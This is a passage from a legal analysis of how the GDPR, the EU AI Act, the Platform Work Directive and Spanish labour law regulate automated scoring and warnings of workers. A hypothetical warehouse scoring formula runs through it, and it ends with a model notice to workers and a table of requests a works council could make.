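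The European authorities are stricter and do not consider automation necessary if a less intrusive method would be effective. They accept that a company with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift them. This narrower reading is more convincing, because almost everything a manager does serves to perform an employment contract, and a broad exception would leave very little of the prohibition in the workplace. It also distinguishes allocating thousands of orders an hour, for which a delivery platform may need software, from disconnecting a rider, which a person can decide. The warehouse has 60 workers and will produce few enough warnings for someone to read each one, so the exception would probably not cover it.

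The other exceptions are of little use to the company. EU or national law can authorise an automated decision if that law includes suitable safeguards, but Spanish employment law gives employers no general permission to automate disciplinary decisions. Explicit consent is as weak a basis for automated decisions as it is for monitoring.

If the contract or consent exception applies, article 22.3 requires the employer to let the worker obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply after the software has decided, so a company with a good appeal procedure still needs an exception. Article 22 does not apply if a supervisor really decides before the warning goes out. An employer may base an automated decision on specially protected data, such as health or union membership, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.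 The warehouse would need one of these if it fed sick leave into the availability score.

Spanish dismissal law also makes it harder to dismiss workers by software. An employer that dismisses someone for disciplinary reasons must set out the facts in a letter, and a worker can learn little from a score of 67 about what she is supposed to have done. In November 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled that employers must normally hear workers before dismissing them on such grounds, so even if software gathers the figures, a person has to listen to the worker's response.

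Platform workers have more specific protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The warehouse is not a platform, so its workers must rely on the general rules.

### How far the GDPR can protect workers

Halefom Abraha, a legal scholar who worked on algorithmic management at Oxford, argued in 2023 that data protection law is useful against algorithmic management but cannot regulate it adequately. The GDPR is a general law that was not designed around an employer's power over workers. Its principles are vague, Article 22 contains several conditions that employers can dispute, and enforcement depends heavily on individuals, who may fear for their jobs. In the warehouse example, Article 22 may cease to apply if a supervisor spends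 five minutes on each warning, even though the score, the threshold and the pressure to work faster are the same.

The best reply is that Article 22 is only one part of the GDPR. The regulation's limits on collecting and reusing data, and its duty to assess high-risk processing, apply whether or not a human makes the decision. Courts have also interpreted Article 22 broadly. SCHUFA extended it to scores that others act on, and the Amsterdam court questioned Uber's account of its review team. Article 88 also allows member states to pass stricter rules for employment. But Abraha is still partly right, because the Uber drivers had to litigate for years with a union's help, and Article 88 protects workers only if their state makes good use of it.

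Ginès i Fabrellas reaches a similar conclusion. She objects that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions exclude those in which a human plays a significant part, and she wants specific legislation on algorithms at work that would cover them. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, whose work she draws on, raises a more basic doubt in *Should we ban automated decision-making?* (2025) about whether a legal right to a human decision should exist at all. A supervisor may be biased or careless, and a worker could reasonably prefer a consistent formula to a manager who dislikes her. That is a good reason not to treat a human signature as sufficient protection. It is a weaker reason to remove the human, because the warehouse formula, though consistent, never accounts for why a worker's availability fell.

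### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system intended to monitor and evaluate workers, allocate tasks based on their behaviour or traits, or make decisions on promotion or dismissal. Its duties apply even when a decision is not solely automated, so they cover many systems that Article 22 does not. The company that develops the system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, and design it so that people can understand its output and override it. The employer must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Approving the system's output without reading it would breach the spirit of the oversight duty and probably the law.

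None of this applies yet, because the high-risk rules for employment now start in December 2027. The Parliament and the Council agreed the new timetable in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). In May 2026, the Spanish government sent Congress a bill that would require effective human supervision wherever AI may affect fundamental rights, according to Esade.

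Even in 2027, the warehouse score might fall outside the AI Act. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A manager who fixes three weights and a threshold has written such rules. If the company trained a model on past performance data to find the weights, the Act would almost certainly apply. Workers could receive identical warnings in both cases, which is a reason not to treat the Act as a substitute for Article 22.

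The Act also leaves much of the employment relationship unregulated. *El Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial*, a revised version of a paper given at a Madrid seminar in January 2025, finds that the Act makes very few direct references to workers and their relationship with the employer. Developers of most workplace systems may assess their own compliance. A system that meets all the Act's high-risk requirements can still be unlawful under data protection or employment law, because the Act does not authorise its use.

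### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited outside limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would undo the stricter reading of the contract exception, so the warehouse could no longer lose the argument just because a supervisor had time to read the warnings.

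The EU has not adopted the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left out the weakening of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still need an agreement with the Parliament. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR proposals tabled by members of the Parliament. In November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study whose authors believe that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. For now the existing Article 22 applies, and the warehouse needs a supervisor who reads the warnings and is willing to cancel them.

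## Establishing what workers must be told about the algorithm

In the warehouse, a supervisor now reads each warning before it goes out. The company still has to decide how much to reveal about the score, and to whom. The GDPR gives each worker a right to information about how the company uses their data. The Workers' Statute gives elected representatives a separate right to information about the algorithms a company uses to manage staff.

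### The individual right and the collective right

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the employer to inform workers without waiting for them to ask. Article 13 covers data collected from the workers themselves, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a customer's rating of a rider. Article 15 lets workers ask for their data and an explanation, and the employer normally has a month to answer. If the employer uses software alone to make a decision of the kind Article 22 restricts, it must say so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the worker.

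The collective right dates from May 2021, when the government added a paragraph to article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute through the Rider Law. Under *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021, de 11 de mayo*, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2021), the works council has a right to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job, including profiling. Law 12/2021 (BOE, 2021) describes the right in the same terms. Despite the law's nickname, this part applies to every company, so it covers the warehouse. But where workers have elected no representatives, nobody receives the information.

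### The 2021 editorial

In the subtitle of her editorial, Ginès i Fabrellas calls the Rider Law a missed opportunity. She approves of its best-known rule, which presumes that delivery riders are employees. But she objects that it leaves out cleaning and care platforms, where most workers are women, and websites that hand out small online tasks. Riders still lack guaranteed hours and do not know for certain which metrics determine who gets an order. She calls not knowing the rules "algorithmic insecurity" in Esade's article on black boxes.

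Ginès i Fabrellas considers the new collective right pioneering in Europe. It has applied since 12 August 2021 and covers decisions that software only partly automates, from hiring to dismissal. Representatives who know which variables the algorithm uses can judge whether those variables are a proper basis for such decisions.

Her first criticism is that representatives also need statistics on results. A rule can look neutral and still harm one group more than another. In the warehouse, peak-hour availability counts for 30% of the score. If women there do more of the childcare, they may receive more warnings, but the works council could not tell this from the formula. It would need to know how many men and how many women had received warnings.

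She also objects that the final text left out an individual right to know the algorithm. The unions had asked for one, but the employers refused, arguing that the algorithm was a trade secret. The disagreement surprised her because the GDPR already gave workers such a right. In her view, the negotiators had negligently overlooked a regulation that applies directly in Spain. The law could have reminded companies of the right and specified when, how often and in what form they must provide the information.

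The GDPR does not define "meaningful information about the logic". Following the European data protection authorities, Ginès i Fabrellas reads it as clear and simple information about the variables, their relative weight, and the consequences of meeting or missing the standard. For the warehouse, that means the three components, their weights and the warning below 70. The source code is not included, since it may be a trade secret and would be indecipherable to workers anyway.

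Her argument that the negotiators were debating an existing right is only partly convincing. As she acknowledges, the GDPR right applies to people subject to fully automated decisions, while the collective right also covers partly automated ones. An individual right covering both would have been new in 2021, and the unions had good reason to want it.

### The trade secret objection

Employers are legitimately concerned that a competitor could copy a valuable system. Ginès i Fabrellas answers that a company can explain how its system works without handing over the system. The preamble to the Rider Law supports her: in it, the government wrote that information about the effects of algorithms on work does not call trade secrets into question.

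But she also accepts that the variables themselves may be a trade secret. This is one reason she does not read article 64.4 as an individual right, since article 65 of the Workers' Statute might require representatives to keep what they learn confidential. That is hard to reconcile with her view that the GDPR entitles each worker to learn the variables and their weights. If all 60 warehouse workers are entitled to know that speed counts for half the score, the company can hardly order the works council to keep it secret. The conflict is smaller where a human takes part in the decision, since only the representatives may then have a right to the information.

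The EU's Court of Justice largely confirmed her answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

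The case concerned article 15 and she had relied on articles 13 and 14, but all three use the same words about the logic. The Court agreed with her that people need an explanation they can understand, not code. It went further than her 2021 list by requiring an explanation of how the company had treated one person's data, but it did not require companies to disclose the weight of every variable. Her reading is compatible with the ruling, but a company might satisfy the Court without following her reading in full.

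The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when an explanation would reveal a trade secret. A company that invokes secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The warehouse could still protect a supplier's code in this way, but it could not refuse all explanation by calling the score confidential.

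The union confederation CCOO sees a common standard on explaining algorithms in this ruling and Spanish Supreme Court ruling 1119/2025, of 11 September. In the Spanish case, the Court gave the foundation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that the government used to check who qualified for an electricity discount. The case is of limited use to workers because Civio relied on rules about public information, which do not apply to ordinary private employers.

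### What Todolí Signes adds

Adrián Todolí Signes, a labour law scholar at the University of Valencia, reads article 64.4 in much the same way but derives more from the rest of the Workers' Statute. In *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo* (2021), he defines an algorithm as an ordered set of operations for solving a problem, whether or not they run on a computer. The warehouse formula would clearly qualify, even if it is too simple to count as AI under the AI Act.

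Ginès i Fabrellas finds the collective right broader than Article 22 of the GDPR but weaker. It applies even if the software only supports a manager's decision, but it entitles workers' representatives only to information, while Article 22 can prohibit the decision. She also thinks that representatives must be told what the company will use the algorithm for and how heavily it will rely on it, because they could not assess the risks otherwise.

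The two rights may also differ in timing. According to Todolí Signes, most scholars think the GDPR requires a company to explain a particular decision after taking it, while a minority think a general explanation beforehand is enough. He counts Ginès i Fabrellas in the majority, although a company could provide everything on her list before it had scored anyone. *Dun & Bradstreet* has since supported the majority view, at least for requests under article 15. Representatives, by contrast, receive only a general explanation under article 64.4. Todolí Signes does not think this entitles them to information about each decision or about the data used to train the system.

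He finds a possible remedy in article 64.5, which requires the employer to consult the works council before making significant changes to how it organises work. The council may also issue a report before the company introduces a new system for controlling work or setting bonuses. Under article 64.6, the company must give it suitable information for these tasks. He concludes that in these cases representatives can probably ask what data the algorithm uses and what decisions it produces. If he is right, they already have a legal basis for requesting some of the statistics that Ginès i Fabrellas found missing. However, she is right that article 64.4 itself does not mention them, and a company could dispute his reading.

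### When a supervisor takes part

The individual right has a gap that neither the editorial nor *Dun & Bradstreet* closes. If the warehouse supervisor really decides on each warning, the company can argue that it has no duty to explain the logic. The GDPR requires the explanation "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so companies may explain other decisions but are not clearly obliged to. A company that adds a conscientious supervisor may therefore owe its workers less explanation than one that leaves the decision to software.

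The worker could still obtain her score and the data behind it, and the company would have to tell her why it uses them. But she might not learn that availability counts for 30%, unless the works council could tell her.

Spain has since partly filled this gap. BOE's *Real Decreto 723/2026, de 9 de septiembre* (2026) was published on 15 September 2026 and took effect on 5 October. This government regulation replaces a 1998 decree on the information workers receive about their contracts and implements part of a 2019 EU directive on transparent working conditions. In the preamble, the government highlights as new a duty to inform workers, "in certain situations", that algorithmic or automated decision systems exist.

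According to Diario Sabemos' *Tu jefe ya no necesita conocerte para decidir sobre ti* (2026), employers must give each worker the guidelines, criteria and operating rules of systems that play a part in decisions on six matters:

- the length or distribution of working time
- the allocation of tasks
- pay
- career progression
- the place of work
- the end of the contract

On that account, a company cannot avoid the duty just by involving a supervisor. The decree gives workers much of the individual right that Ginès i Fabrellas found missing in 2021, but it does not appear to require the statistics she asked for. A written warning is not on the list, so the warehouse could argue that its score falls outside the decree. That argument would be hard to maintain if repeated warnings lead to dismissal or if workers with low scores lose their choice of shifts.

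Under the decree, people who already have a contract can also request any information they lack, and the company has 30 days to provide it, according to Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información* (2026). New workers should no longer have to wait up to two months, as they could under the old rules. The ministry also promised a model document for employers.

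The government based the new duty partly on the AI Act, which will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, even if a human made them. It allows member states to give workers more protection. The Act's high-risk rules for employment do not apply yet, but Spain's decree already does.

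### The Platform Work Directive

Spain almost certainly missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for implementing the Platform Work Directive. Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley* (2026) shows that the labour ministry was still collecting opinions from 31 July to 14 August, before drafting a bill. The ministry considered a law necessary because the changes could affect existing statutes, but the general election of 29 November left very little chance of passing one. An emergency decree-law, like the one used for riders in 2021, would have been faster, but there is no sign that the government adopted one.

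The delay matters because the directive goes further than current Spanish law. It covers all kinds of platforms, not just delivery companies, and systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters these systems use and their relative importance, and explain decisions such as suspending an account. They may not collect data while someone is not working or process data about a worker's emotional state. Until Spain implements the directive, a rider generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company, although Spanish courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

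### Whether data protection law is enough

The warehouse example supports the premise of Ginès i Fabrellas's DigitalWORK project that the rules are fragmented and centred on data protection rather than labour. To find out why she scored 67, a worker may have to consult the GDPR, the Workers' Statute and the 2026 decree, each of which applies in different circumstances. The labour ministry makes a similar point in its consultation document, where it says that data protection and AI law are not specifically about labour and need to be adjusted to working life. The 2026 decree is labour regulation, which weakens the premise a little, but it also adds another text to consult.

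Some scholars want data rules written for workers. In a 2023 blueprint for regulating algorithmic management, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Halefom Abraha and their colleagues proposed banning some kinds of monitoring and giving information rights to workers and their representatives. Todolí Signes criticises the GDPR for neglecting the collective side of work, because individual workers often cannot tell that a company is breaking the rules. He sees information as a first step towards negotiating over how the algorithm works.

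Others focus more on enforcing existing law. Worker Info Exchange, an organisation founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, supported the drivers in the Amsterdam cases against Uber. The appeal court ordered the company to explain automated decisions and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

Ginès i Fabrellas partly agrees with both camps, arguing in the editorial that the right already exists and also asking legislators to spell it out. That seems sensible. Better enforcement would help a worker whom software has dismissed without explanation, but it would do little for one whose supervisor makes the final decision if the law does not clearly require the company to explain the software's part in it. Specific rules can require that explanation, but they too need enforcement. Under the scale of fines that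 Spain adopted in 2021, a company that fails to give a worker written information about the essential terms of the contract can be fined at most €750.

### A notice and a list of requests for the warehouse

The company could give the worker who scored 67 this notice:

> The company uses software to calculate a monthly score from your scanner and shift records. Speed counts for 50%, availability at peak hours for 30% and accuracy for 20%. This month you scored 60 for speed, 60 for availability and 95 for accuracy, which gives a weighted total of 67. The software proposes a written warning for any total below 70. You would have reached 70 with a score of 70 for availability or 66 for speed. Your supervisor will decide whether to issue the warning. Before then, you can tell him about anything the score does not take into account, such as illness or caring for a child. Repeated warnings can lead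 to dismissal. You can ask for a copy of your data, correct mistakes, object to this use of your data or complain to the Spanish data protection authority. Your works council has the full rules.

The notice contains the variables, weights and consequences that Ginès i Fabrellas asks for, and the comparison that the Court of Justice suggested. It adds to the general privacy information that the company must already have given, including how long the company keeps the data and who receives them.

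A notice like this is easy to write for a fixed formula, but if the warehouse used a trained model, the weight of each factor might vary from worker to worker. Esade reports that Irene Unceta, one of its AI specialists, distinguishes deliberate secrecy from the complexity of models whose creators cannot trace how they reach a decision. The warehouse could avoid secrecy by publishing its formula. With a complex model, it would have to test which changes in the data alter the result, and it should not use the model if it cannot give workers a reliable explanation.

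The works council could request more than any individual worker:

| Request | Basis |
|---|---|
| Every algorithm that affects staff, and the decisions it affects | Article 64.4, as Todolí Signes reads it |
| The components, weights, threshold and any later changes | Article 64.4 |
| How much supervisors rely on the score, and whether they can overrule it | Article 64.4, as Todolí Signes reads it |
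| The data that go into the score and, for a trained model, the training data | Articles 64.5 and 64.6, though the company may dispute this |
| Scores, warnings and cancelled warnings by sex, age, contract and shift | Articles 64.5 and 64.6, though the company may dispute this |
| A chance to issue a report before the system starts | Article 64.5 |
| The assessment of risks to health from the pace of work | Spain's law on occupational risks, through the safety delegates |

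If an outside supplier built the software, the company should obtain this information before it signs the contract. According to Esade's article, companies have to understand the systems they buy and share that knowledge with workers' representatives. In a workforce of 60, a monthly table of warnings by shift could identify individuals. To prevent this, the company could combine several months or merge small groups, and the council would still see whether women or part-time staff receive warnings more often.
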